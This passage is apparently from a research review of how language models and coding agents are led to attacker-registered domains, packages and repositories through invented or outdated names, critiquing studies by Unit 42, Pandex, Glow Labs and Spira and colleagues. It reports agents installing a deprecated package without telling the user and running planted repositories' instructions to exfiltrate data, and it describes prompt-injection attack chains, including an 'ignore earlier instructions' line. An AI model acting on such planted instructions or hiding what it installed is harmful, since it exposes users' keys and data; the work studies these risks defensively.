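| Model from June 2025 | 27.5% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 34.64% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 32.52% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 43.10% |

A high temperature made things worse, but lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 didn't help.

These percentages don't measure how often a model would mislead an ordinary user. The prompts encouraged invention, and the count left out answers in which a model said it didn't know. The researchers also counted each distinct address once, however often it appeared. Suppose a model gives the right login page 95 times out of 100 and a different invented address each of the other five times. Five of its six distinct addresses are invented (83%), but a user has only a 5% chance of getting one of them. For comparison, Rao and colleagues found that between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links that commercial models and research agents cited didn't work, and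 that count included wrong paths on genuine sites.

Threat databases already listed 13,229 of the 2.1 million addresses (0.61%) as malicious, mostly for spreading malware. The share was nearly the same for both models and at all three temperatures. This proves, as Unit 42 says, that models recommend malicious sites, but it is weak evidence about invented domains. A database can only list a site that somebody has already found, so a model may have learned the address from its training data. Some addresses may also belong to genuine sites that someone had hacked.

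### How many domains an attacker could register

The conflict in Unit 42's figures, mentioned earlier, affects estimates of how large the danger is. The 809,455 addresses that didn't resolve yielded about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register, but the models supposedly made up the whole domain in only 10.8% of those addresses (about 87,630). Each address has only one registrable domain, so at least 162,000 of the registrable domains must come from addresses whose domains supposedly exist.

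The most likely explanation is that the researchers sorted the addresses by which parts they contain. An address such as https://docs.example.com/install has a subdomain and a path whether or not anyone holds example.com. The article's examples fit this explanation. All three addresses listed for the postal marketplace have a subdomain, such as "admin" or "billing", although nobody held the domain when the models produced them. Sorting this way would also explain how DNS lookups, which ignore the path, could find some 400,000 addresses in which supposedly only the path was wrong.

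If this is right, 10.8% is much too low an estimate of the dangerous share. Each of the 250,000 domains came from at least one address, so at least 31% of the addresses that didn't resolve had a domain that was free to register. The true share could be far higher, and harmless addresses may not be the majority.

The 250,000 figure may also be wrong. One passage in the article gives it as the number of domains left after reducing all 809,455 addresses to their domains, which would include domains that are already registered. Outsiders would need the list of domains to tell which explanation is correct. The article also reports that the June model invented whole domains more often, in 20.0% of its addresses that didn't resolve. Without the list, the meaning of this finding is unclear too, because the model may just have written more addresses without a subdomain or path.

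### Predictability and lead time

Unit 42 uses two measures to judge which invented domains would be most valuable to an attacker. "Thermal hallucination persistence" is how consistently a model gives the same domain at different temperatures. If a domain still appears at a temperature of 0.1, it is among the model's most probable answers, so other users are more likely to get it too. "Cross-model hallucination consensus" means that different models give the same invented domain for the same prompt.

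Both measures are sensible, but the article gives no formula or threshold for either and doesn't report how many domains scored well on them. Two models are also too few to show much of a consensus. A domain that keeps appearing when prompts are meant to make a model invent domains may never appear in reply to an ordinary question.

The researchers also calculate a lead time, which they call the adversarial exploitation window:

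lead time = date of registration − date on which the researchers' system first produced the domain.

A positive number means that the researchers had the name before the attacker registered it. A negative number means that the attacker came first.

The lead time between the system producing a domain name and someone registering it depends heavily on when the researchers happened to query the models. In one case, the same person registered two domains within 18 minutes of each other, but their lead times are 45 and 40 days because the system had produced one name five days before the other. Anyone else with access to the same models could have queried them months earlier.

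### The cases

Unit 42 describes six domains. It withholds the brands and most of each name.

| Target | Lead time | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A copy of the marketplace that stole card, bank and identity details |
| Customers of a national postal service | 51 days | A malicious Android app |
| Users of a sports betting site | 45 days | A copy of the site that stole login details |
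| Users of a rival betting site | 40 days | Another copy, by the same attacker |
| Customers of a regional European bank | 35 days | Not described; someone had held the domain before |
| IT staff at a large bank in the United Arab Emirates | −11 months | A site that stole login details |

The study's summary gives lead times of 18 to 51 days, but none of these cases has a lead time of 18 days. The 18-day figure may belong to a seventh domain, apparently an imitation benefits portal, which appears in a list at the end of the article without any account of an attack.

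In the marketplace case, the system produced 13 addresses on the same domain on 8 March 2026. They came from both models and all three temperatures. On 31 March someone registered the domain and put up a phishing site, which the researchers detected the same day. The software behind the site, Montana Empire, repeatedly copied the real shop's pages to keep the imitation up to date. On the attacker's server, the researchers found a project folder from an AI coding assistant, with session logs showing that the attacker had used the assistant to build the site.

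Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and the researchers both arrived at the domain through a model's prediction, or "via the same mechanism". But the logs, as the researchers describe them, show only that the attacker used AI to write software. The conclusion would need logs showing that the attacker asked the assistant for a domain name or took one from its output.

In the postal app case, five of the six combinations of model and temperature produced an "admin" address on an unregistered domain on 18 February 2026. An attacker registered the domain on 10 April and put up a page in the postal service's exact brand colour. The page claimed that the malicious app had a 4.8-star rating and more than two million users.

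In both cases, the models had invented addresses for people who run or build on the service, such as an administrative dashboard or a test environment for payments, but the attackers targeted ordinary customers. Someone who followed the model's suggestion would have gone to a host like admin.example.com, not to the front page of an imitation shop. The researchers don't report that any of those hosts responded to requests. The attackers may well have planned to reach victims another way, perhaps by email or text message.

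### Whether the attackers got the names from a model

Most of the names join a brand to an ordinary word, such as "login", "app" or "business". This is called combosquatting, and criminals can do it without a model. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) cites an earlier study that found that nearly 60% of such abusive domains lasted more than 1,000 days. Models learn from text that contains many genuine addresses built the same way, so it isn't surprising that they produce some of the names criminals choose.

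In the case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates, the models produced the name 11 months after an attacker had registered it, so the name was evidently predictable. This suggests that defenders can use the names a model invents to decide which domains to watch. But the attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, before the June model came out and no later than the April model did, so it's very unlikely that the name came from either of them. The attacker could have asked an older model, but ordinary guesswork explains the choice just as well.

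That date also contradicts Unit 42's claim that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, and so can't have learned the names from their training data. The Emirati bank's domain was registered before at least one of the models came out, though probably still too late to be in either model's training data. The European bank's domain is a bigger problem for the claim. Someone had held it before, so the models may have remembered a real address rather than invented one. The attacker may also have wanted it for its old links and visitors.

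### What a control group would show

If the figure of 250,000 is right, the researchers watched about 270 domains per brand. With that many guesses, some are bound to match names that criminals choose, whoever makes them. The article doesn't say how many of the 250,000 domains were registered during the study, or how many of those registrations were harmless.

To find out whether attackers favor the names that models invent, the researchers would need a control group of names that no model produced. A simple program could join the same brands to words that criminals commonly use, and the researchers could watch both lists for the same period. If attackers registered 50 names from each list, the invented names would be no more attractive than ordinary guesses. If they registered 50 invented names and only five from the control group, the researchers could reasonably suspect that attackers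 were consulting models. The comparison would have to account for the wording of the names, since a famous bank's name followed by "login" is an obvious target whether or not a model produces it.

Churilov made a similar comparison for software packages, but it tests whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. An early list of names that all five models seemed to have invented was accidentally made public for about six months. After Churilov rechecked the list, 104 names remained. While the list was public, people registered one of those 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. Publishing the list made no visible difference, but the groups were so small that the test could have detected only a rise to about 10%. Models had invented all the names in both groups, so the comparison can't show whether invented names attract more registrations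 than others.

The phantom domain study also lacks figures on visitors. Palo Alto Networks has the data to estimate them, since its Unit 42 team counted DNS requests in an earlier study of newly registered domains with AI-related names. A similar count for the phantom domains would show whether anyone visited them, though not who.

Palo Alto Networks sells protection against malicious domains. The article lists the company's products both before and after the findings, and it concludes that only a watch list like the company's own deals with the root of the problem. This commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, and the researchers published digital fingerprints of the phishing software and the Android app so that others can identify the files. But the article doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment, and they have to ask the company for the full domain names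 to check the registration dates.

The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes phantom squatting as an incident with "realized harm", including credential theft. The entry's description and classification are AI-generated and based on the study itself, so the entry doesn't independently confirm the harm.

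### Why filters miss a new domain

A newly registered domain isn't on any list of malicious sites yet and hasn't had time to build up a reputation score. Unit 42 saw attackers put up malicious content within hours of registration. They can keep the domain off the lists longer by showing harmless pages to automated scanners, or by hiding the site behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out.

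Any new phishing site benefits from this gap, not just those on invented domains. Phishers normally have to send out a link, though, and a spam filter may catch the message. If a model supplies the address, there is no message to catch. The researchers call this way of reaching victims a defining characteristic of phantom squatting, but its value to an attacker depends on how many visitors models send.

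A recent registration date is a warning sign that anyone can look up. But blocking every new domain that contains a brand's name would also block many of the brand's own, since companies register such names for new products and to keep them away from attackers. Models are poor at telling the difference without help. When Mashood and Nabeel showed four models domains that belonged to a given brand, the models recognised only 8% to 26% of them from memory, but 67% to 80% with access to registration records.

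### Other tests of invented domains

Writing in 2025 for Netcraft, a company that finds phishing sites and has them taken down, Rashid described the first well-known test of invented login addresses. The test has two advantages over the later study. Its prompts were ordinary questions, such as one from someone who had lost a bookmark and needed the login page, and it counted domains, so wrong paths and subdomains couldn't inflate the total. But it covered only 50 brands and used the GPT-4.1 models, which are now well out of date.

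Of the 97 domains in Rashid's test, 33 (34%) didn't belong to the brands. Rashid writes that the figure is 34% of 131 hosts, but the breakdown shows that it refers to the domains those hosts were on. The test counted each domain once, however many answers contained it, so the true error rate per question could be much lower. Rashid mistakenly treats the result as meaning that the models were wrong a third of the time, and Alger (2025) repeated the mistake in *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models*. The models did worse on small banks and credit unions than on global brands, probably because the training data mentions them less often.

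Mashood and Nabeel ran the closest thing to a test of newer models, asking four models to list exactly 50 domains belonging to each of 36 brands. When the models had no tools, 54% to 82% of the domains they listed belonged to the brand, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest because it made up domains for companies with fewer domains, though it was perfect on well-known brands. Asking for exactly 50 must have encouraged this, since a model that knows only 20 has to invent the rest or give a shorter list. The 18% to 46% that didn't belong to the brand may not all be free to register, because squatters or unrelated companies may own some of them.

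When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a search tool in this test, its share of correct domains fell from 74% to 5%. The search timed out for most of the brands, and the model filled its lists with plausible domains that didn't exist. An agent whose search tool fails could also fall back on invented addresses.

As of autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the phantom domain study, or a count of AI agents arriving at invented domains. The nearest evidence is about human visitors. Schmitt-Bush (2025), in *Hallucinated URLs*, reports that ChatGPT sent people to pages that didn't exist on a real website, and that some of those pages had repeated visits. The article, published by the search marketing company SE Ranking, recommends studying such visits because they show what readers hoped to find. The website's domain already had a legitimate holder, so no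 attacker could have received the visitors. Researchers could measure visits to phantom domains by registering a sample of them, putting up harmless pages and counting the requests.

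## Wrong addresses in genuine documentation

An agent that invents nothing can still end up at an attacker's address if the documentation it copies from is wrong. This can happen without anyone tampering with the page, because the company that wrote it may have made a mistake or the address may have changed hands since. The best evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup. They looked for unclaimed names in files written for AI agents, registered a few and waited for visits.

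### How the mistakes get there

According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, documentation can name an unregistered package because of human error, a bad copy and paste, a renamed or abandoned package, or text made up by a model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* adds that companies sometimes write the installation guide before finishing the product. If the guide uses a provisional name and the package is released under another, the installation instructions name a package that never existed.

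If a company renames a package but keeps the old name, outdated instructions install old code, which may have known flaws but still comes from the company. If the company gives up the old name, a stranger may be able to take it. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, makes this difficult for popular packages. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026), an owner can't remove a package that was downloaded 300 or more times in the past week, has several owners, or is required by other public packages.

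Tom's Hardware also cites an analysis of 13 million packages, in which between 30% and nearly 60% of those for Node.js, Go and .NET became inactive within two years of release. These figures show how quickly documentation can go out of date, but not how many package names are available to register, because an inactive package normally still has an owner.

Models can also invent names when they write documentation, which other people then copy. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found an invented JavaScript package name in instructions written for agents. The name had spread to 237 repositories by the time he registered it. Some of these were probably copies of others, since anyone can copy a whole GitHub repository, errors included. But an agent can pick up the wrong name from any copy, and so can a future model during training. A model that sees an invented name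 hundreds of times may remember it as well as a real one.

Mistakes in files for agents may also last longer than mistakes on ordinary pages, because people seldom open these files and so don't report the mistakes. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) reports that 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies published an llms.txt file, and that none of the 110 had any control that would detect a change to it. "None" is probably too strong, because an outsider can look for a published signature but can't see a company's internal monitoring.

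Someone who finds a mistake may not know whom to tell. On 1 November 2026 a directory of programming interfaces requested several machine-readable files from its providers' websites. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) reports that 7,588 (28%) of the 26,886 sites that answered served an llms.txt, which contains instructions for agents, but only 2,485 served a security.txt, which lists where to report security problems. At least 5,103 sites therefore had an llms.txt but no security.txt.

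### What the researchers found in the files

Hertz and colleagues scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 files, counting both llms.txt and llms-full.txt, a longer version that many sites also publish. According to Schneier on Security, 120 of these files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain.

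*Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), an article in the Russian computer security magazine Xakep, reports 227 bad references. Tom's Hardware gives slightly different totals of 8,565 files and 237 references. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

By either count, about 1.5% of the files contained a bad reference. If no site had more than two files, at least 4,133 of the 6,214 domains had at least one. That is two thirds, far above the 28% of interface providers. The researchers may have picked domains they already knew had the files, or counted some replies that weren't really llms.txt files. The second is an easy mistake to make. When Common Crawl requested the files from a large sample of sites, 136,578 of the 1,287,207 successful replies were robots.txt files at the wrong path, according to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites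 Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*.

Some of the 227 references may also be the correct names of companies' private packages, in which case the danger is dependency confusion.

The unclaimed packages were spread across six registries, including those for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. The domains included expired .dev and .io registrations and abandoned subdomains at hosting services.

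### What happened when they registered some of the names

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless Python and JavaScript (Node.js) packages. Any machine that ran one of these packages contacted the researchers' server. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes, and one from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour. A few dozen more followed from startups and other Fortune 500 companies.

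The packages also reported which programs had led to the installation. An operating system keeps track of which program started which, so if a coding agent opens a command line and the command line starts the Python installer, all three appear in the chain. The chains included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. The three companies hadn't responded to requests for comment when the news came out.

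This is much better evidence than a download count, such as the 30,000 downloads of Lanyado's package, because automatic scanners also download new packages and sometimes run them. The Ruby registry, for example, analyses every upload partly by running it, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. A scanner could easily have caused the contact after four minutes. Researchers can use the chain of programs to tell an agent from a scanner or a person typing a command, but the press reports don't say how many of the few dozen contacts came from agents.

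The study therefore proves that agents on company machines installed packages that nobody had vouched for. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers saw only the machines that ran their packages. An agent that read the same instructions but checked the name or asked its user instead of installing the package would have left no trace.

The reported contacts also came only from packages. The researchers found references to unregistered domains too, but none of the accounts mentions a visit to a domain they had registered. Domains would have been harder to test this way, because a package runs on the visitor's machine and can report what started it, while a web server receives only a request, which may not identify the agent that sent it. The study therefore shows that genuine documentation names domains an attacker could register, but it doesn't show that agents visit them.

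### The Clerk case

The researchers also found a name that somebody else had already taken. Clerk, which sells login and user-management software, had a file for agents containing the command "npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection". It looks like an ordinary Clerk command, and in one situation it was one.

The npx tool, which comes with npm, runs a program by name. It first looks for the program in the packages installed in the project. If the program isn't there, npx downloads the package of that name from the public registry and runs it. Clerk does supply a program with this name, but inside a package called @clerk/eslint-plugin. Only Clerk can publish packages whose names begin with "@clerk/", but anyone could register the program's own name as a package. An agent that hadn't installed Clerk's plugin would therefore run whatever a stranger had published under that name instead of Clerk's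 program.

Xakep reports that Clerk itself drew this distinction and corrected the problem after the researchers warned the company. The command was incomplete rather than false, and it would have worked for an employee who tested it on a machine with the plugin installed.

Press accounts say that an unknown attacker used the unclaimed name to distribute malware, but the public record describes something milder. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists two versions of the package, both flagged by an automatic analysis on 24 July 2026. According to the entry, the later version contained no working code for the task its name suggested, and on installation it sent the user's name, the machine's name, the current folder and the time to an anonymous address.

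That is malicious, since the user hasn't agreed to it and the details could help someone plan a further attack. But the entry calls the package a reconnaissance probe and doesn't mention stolen passwords or a way for the attacker to control the machine. It also calls the package a typosquat, which is misleading because Clerk's instructions gave exactly this name. Hertz and colleagues' own packages also reported back to their makers, so it's impossible to tell from the behaviour alone whether a criminal or another researcher registered the name. The address that received the data contained "depconf", presumably short for dependency confusion. Whoever registered the name may have been testing many names for that weakness without having read Clerk's file.

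Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a Bosnian news report, notes that it isn't known whether the package reached anyone through Clerk's file. The case shows that a stranger can claim a name that appears in a real vendor's instructions while those instructions are still online, but it doesn't show an agent doing harm as a result.

### Did the agents read llms.txt?

The chain of programs behind an installation shows what started it, but not where the agent found the package's name. The name could have come from llms.txt, from an ordinary documentation page with the same mistake, from a repository or from the user. The source matters because most llms.txt files seem to go unread.

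The largest study of their use is Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)*. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined server logs and traffic for 137,210 domains. It found that 28% of them published an llms.txt and that 97% of those files received no requests, leaving roughly 1,150 that did. Common Crawl also cites a smaller test by Semrush, another marketing company, which checked one site's server records over two months. The names GPTBot, ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and Google-Extended never appeared in those records.

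The Semrush test provides little evidence about coding agents. The first three names belong to programs that collect pages in bulk for AI companies, whereas a coding agent fetches a page when its user's task requires it. Google-Extended never appears in server logs as a visitor because it is only a label that sites use in robots.txt to limit what Google does with their pages.

The Ahrefs figure is more relevant, but it gives every site the same weight, and coding agents have little reason to visit most websites. In Common Crawl's July 2026 analysis of about 584,000 llms.txt files, 68% came from a plugin or template, and Wix, a service for building websites, accounted for 41% of all the files. More than a fifth had no links. It doesn't matter much whether an agent reads a hairdresser's file, which probably contains no installation commands. A software company's file is far more likely to contain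 such commands and to attract agents that will run them.

The low readership weakens the case that llms.txt was the route in this study, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. If agents seldom open these files, they may have got a wrong name from the ordinary documentation instead. In the researchers' own trials, an agent ran the planted package after a prompt asked it to use a vendor's documentation, without mentioning llms.txt. This doesn't show what the agents on company machines had read.

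Agents also take package names from memory. Glow Labs, a security research group, examined transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. (An MCP server is a program that connects agents to other software using a standard called the Model Context Protocol.) In 98% of these sessions, the name appeared to come from the model's training data. In one example, the agent chose an old, unmaintained server from Anthropic over GitHub's own current one. In another, the agent looked up a package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

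These packages weren't free to register, so they aren't cases of squatting. The 98% also covers only sessions that involved an outdated server. But the packages show that an agent's choice of package doesn't prove it has read the current documentation. Memory is a less likely explanation for the names in Hertz's study, since a package that never existed will usually appear in few places. By contrast, the model may have seen many references to a renamed or abandoned package from when it was genuine.

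The most likely explanation is that most of the agents followed a vendor's documentation in some form. Mondo reports that the researchers warn the problem extends beyond the two kinds of file. A company that deletes its llms.txt but leaves the same command on its website may therefore gain little.

### What else Common Crawl found in the files

Common Crawl's strictest test for instructions aimed at the reading model flagged only ten files. Four contained genuine instructions, including one to ignore earlier instructions and fetch a second file, and in all four the author had deliberately added the text to make a point. The rest were false alarms, mostly documentation that quoted special markers to explain them. The low count is reassuring about planted instructions, but such a test wouldn't detect a command that names an unregistered package, because the command looks like any other.

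The analysis gives an example of a file going out of date. One site's llms.txt said it blocked Common Crawl's crawler "as of June 2026", while its robots.txt allowed the crawler. Installation commands can become inconsistent in the same way when a company updates its main documentation but not the version for agents.

The 73,000 files generated by All in One SEO, a plugin for search marketing, had a median of 138 links. If these links come from the site's own list of pages, most will point to its own domain, where an outdated path is usually harmless. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* also reports that 44.9% of the files advertised an agent endpoint, an address where an agent can connect directly to a service. An expired endpoint address could be worse than a dead link, because the agent might send the user's data to it as well as read from it.

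### Lapsed domains

A lapsed domain is most dangerous when the documentation has instructions to download a script from it and run the script immediately, which is a common way to install software. Whoever registers the domain next can replace the script, while the instructions on the vendor's own site stay the same.

Many domains that look abandoned already have a new owner. In Common Crawl's sample, nearly 15,000 llms.txt files (2.54%) came from parked domains and advertised those domains to agents. An agent that follows an old link to such a domain may find a page written for agents. So far these pages seem to be sales pitches, but an attacker could easily imitate them.

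A lapsed domain can even make a correct package name unsafe. A developer's account at a package registry is usually tied to an email address. If that address is on an expired domain, an attacker can register the domain, receive mail sent to the address and reset the account's password. The attacker can then publish a new version of the genuine package, and an agent or person reading the documentation would have no reason to suspect it, since the name is correct. PyPI, the main registry for Python, now checks for expired domains to prevent this, tl;dr sec reports.

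### Subdomains that come free

Normally a stranger can't take over a subdomain, but hosting services are an exception. Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify let developers put a program online under a subdomain of a domain that the service owns. Pandex says the bad references it found included abandoned subdomains at all four services, and that these were available to whoever claimed them first. This fits how such services work, since the project name a developer picks becomes part of the address and can become available again when the project is gone. But Tom's Hardware doesn't say how many of these subdomains there were or whether the researchers managed to claim any.

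InstaTunnel's scenario is similar, except that the old address in the documentation comes from a tunnelling service.

An attacker can claim such an address only if the service lets users choose the name. Localtunnel, a free open-source service, gives users the subdomain they request if nobody is using it at the time. An attacker who found an old localtunnel address in a project's documentation could therefore request it. Cloudflare's free quick tunnels assign random names, so an attacker would be extremely unlikely to receive the right one. Services that reserve a name for an account are safer while the account keeps it.

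The scenario is therefore possible with some services, but nobody seems to have published a count of old tunnel addresses in documentation, or of agents that visit them. Pandex's list comes closest, but it covers hosting companies, where a project may stay online for years. Tunnel addresses are mainly for short tests, so fewer of them probably end up in published documentation. Researchers could find out by searching public repositories for tunnel services' domains and checking which of the old names are available.

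## What agents do with a wrong address

A wrong address from a model's memory does no harm if the agent looks the address up before using it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the agent treats what it finds there. Spira and colleagues tested both behaviors in working coding assistants and personal assistants. Most of what is known about agents, as opposed to models answering from memory, comes from those tests.

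### Searching before downloading

Cursor CLI is the command-line version of Cursor, a coding assistant that can run models from several companies. In one test, the researchers asked it 1,500 times for one of five recent GitHub repositories, giving the project's name but not its owner. They used three models, varied the wording, and logged the assistant's tool calls to see whether it had searched the web before writing the command to clone the repository. It produced an address in 1,381 of the runs.

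| | Right repository | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) | 939 |
| Didn't search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) | 442 |
| All runs | 881 (63.8%) | 500 (36.2%) | 1,381 |

The agent chose whether to search, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the models were very unlikely to know these owners from memory, and it's hard to see what besides searching would explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points.

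The overall figure of 36% is less informative because it depends on the mix of models and wordings. A larger share of requests of the kind that lead to a search would have lowered it. The 500 wrong addresses also include some that an attacker couldn't register, such as those under existing accounts.

One project probably accounts for most of the 62 mistakes that followed a search, because other projects have the same name and a search doesn't show which one the user meant. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to clone this project, the agent searched every time and still chose wrongly in 55% of runs.

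The 93.4% may also be too optimistic for a real attack. The researchers didn't register any of the wrong names for this part of the study, so the search results contained no impostors they had planted. An attacker's copy of the project, with the same name and description, could appear next to the original. A new repository would probably rank low in a web search at first, but nobody seems to have measured this.

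### Which assistants and models search

In another test, the researchers told two assistants to clone each of ten recent repositories. They ran each request 50 times in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and 20 times per model in Cursor CLI. The error rates below leave out runs that produced no usable address.

| Assistant and model | Runs with a search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
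| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 | 59% to 99% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |

Gemini CLI never found the right repository without a search. In 26% of its 500 runs, it would have gone to a name an attacker could have registered, and for two of the ten projects that share was 72%. In another 43% of runs it produced no address, which is inconvenient for the user but safe.

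Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes, although it skipped the search in about a quarter of its runs. It gave an address in only 155 runs, so it seems that it mostly didn't guess when it hadn't searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right whenever it searched, but when it didn't search, it guessed and was always wrong.

The rate at which models hallucinate repositories ranges from 0% to 100% in the paper's tables, depending on the assistant, the model, the project and the wording of the request. The abstract gives a lower maximum, "up to 85%", which SecurityWeek repeated.

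Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is "the critical variable". Comparing Gemini CLI with Cursor CLI doesn't prove this, because the two ran different versions of Gemini. In a smaller but more convincing test, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash in the January and April 2026 versions of Cursor CLI, with 20 runs for each of three wordings. The January version searched in 5% to 15% of runs and was wrong in 65% to 75%. When told to clone the project, the April version searched in 95% of runs and was wrong in 5.6%. The model was the same, so the change must have come from Cursor's software or the services behind it.

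How often an agent searches the web also depends on its model. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, researchers sent the same 1,000 general questions to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the variation comes from the standing instructions that each company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made with the same instructions, so most of the difference between those two models remained.

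In the same experiment, models answered more accurately when they didn't search than when they did. The researchers take this as a sign that models are good at recognising when they don't need to look something up. If so, repository owners are an exception. In the Cursor CLI test, an agent that skipped the search was wrong 99% of the time, presumably because the invented owner looked as plausible to the model as a real one.

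### How the wording switches searching on and off

Spira and colleagues tried nine wordings for librepods, the AirPods program, in the April version of Cursor CLI, with 20 runs for each model. The table shows five of the wordings. The first number in each cell is the share of runs with a search, and the second is the share of wrong addresses.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
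|---|---|---|---|
| "clone librepods" | 94% / 6% | 0% / 100% | 94% / 6% |
| "I need to clone librepods" | 79% / 26% | 45% / 65% | 100% / 0% |
| "what's the git clone command for librepods" | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 5% |
| "give me the clone URL for librepods" | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| "print a shell command to clone librepods" | 10% / 90% | 80% / 20% | 0% / 100% |

All five requests mean nearly the same thing to a programmer, but changing "clone" to "print a shell command to clone" raised GPT-5.2's error rate from 6% to 100% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 100% to 20%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini may have treated the request to print a command as a writing task that needs no research, but that doesn't explain why Claude's error rate fell.

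Questions were the safest wording for this project, but with the project that shares its name with others, all three models still got questions wrong about half the time. No wording was safe for every model and project, and users can't know which wording will make a given assistant search.

GPT-5.2 must have given no usable address in most of the 20 runs behind its 0% / 0%, so there was little or nothing to mark wrong. It can't have recalled the right address every time, because only four addresses given without a search were right in the whole experiment.

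These numbers changed considerably in another batch of results in the same paper. The researchers asked for librepods 100 times with each of seven models in Cursor CLI. Gemini 3 Flash named the right owner in 85% of its answers, while GPT-5.2 gave one particular wrong name in 84%. No wording in the table above produces both results. The paper describes the request for this batch both as an instruction to clone the project and as a request for a shell command. In the table, GPT-5.2 is right nearly every time with the first wording, and Gemini is wrong nearly every time with the second. Something other than the wording must have differed between the two batches, perhaps the software version.

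### From the planted repository to the attacker's instructions

To test a complete attack, the researchers registered the most common wrong owner name for librepods and put a copy of the project under it. They then asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cline) for the project by name, running 20 trials for each configuration.

The attack succeeds only if the assistant downloads the planted repository instead of the real one and then carries out the instructions inside. The researchers measured the rate of each step and multiplied the two rates, which gave products from 20% to 65%. (The text of the paper gives this range for the download alone, but the table shows that it belongs to the product.) This product corresponds to p × u × d for one project in the earlier formula, N × p × u × d, so if 1,000 people had made the same request, between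 200 and 650 of them would have been harmed.

The researchers planted two kinds of material. One was a program that imitated the theft of access keys, with documentation that presented it as a routine installation check. The other was instructions for the agent to use its own tools, for instance to send a summary of the conversation to the researchers' server. The keys were fake, and the researchers used their own machine.

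Some of the instructions openly addressed AI agents and would be easy for a scanner to recognise. The documentation for the imitation theft didn't address an AI at all and would have looked ordinary to a human reader. Both kinds worked on several assistants, and no assistant refused because of their content. The researchers conclude that the download is the decisive step, because the agent then trusts the attacker's files as much as it would trust the real project's.

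Some agents needed more from the user than others. Gemini CLI and Cline often opened the documentation by themselves after the download, so a single request was enough. By default, Cline also ran some kinds of program without asking. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a second message, such as a question about how to run the program. Needing a second message is a weak obstacle, because most people who download a program want to run it. In one trial, an agent found an error in the planted program, repaired it and ran it again until it worked, though the researchers didn't count how often this happens.

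These rates are imprecise because they come from only 20 trials. If the measured rate is 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and if it is 65%, from about 43% to 82%. Small differences between assistants could therefore be due to chance. An assistant's result also depends on which model its user has selected. In the wording test, two of the three models in Cursor CLI nearly always found the right librepods repository when told to clone it.

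The choice of target matters more. Librepods was popular and too recent for most models to know, and models gave the same wrong owner for it unusually often. An attacker would look for such projects, so Librepods is a reasonable test of what an attack can achieve, but a poor guide to the risk in an average download. Every request in these tests also gave only the project's name, whereas many users paste the full address from the project's page, which leaves the agent nothing to guess.

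It's also unclear how far the experiment tested GitHub's own checks. The researchers write in one passage that they briefly put the harmful instructions in the public repository, but in the sections on ethics and limitations they write that the public copy was harmless and that they changed the files only after downloading them. If the second account is right, GitHub never had a chance to detect and remove the material, which it might do in a real attack.

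### Installing skills

Personal assistants did worse with skills than most coding assistants did with repositories. The researchers prompted each assistant with "install" followed by a skill's display name and checked which slug it chose. They ran ten trials per combination, each by hand on a freshly installed assistant.

| What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | Trials that led to an unregistered slug |
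|---|---|---|
| Four models | One skill, in OpenClaw | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| 14 skills | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in OpenClaw | 127 of 140 (91%) |
| Three assistants and three skills | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 of 90 (94%) |

The skill in the first test was the second most downloaded on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations. None of the four models ever chose the right slug. In the two trials that didn't lead to an unregistered slug, the assistant installed a different skill that somebody had already published.

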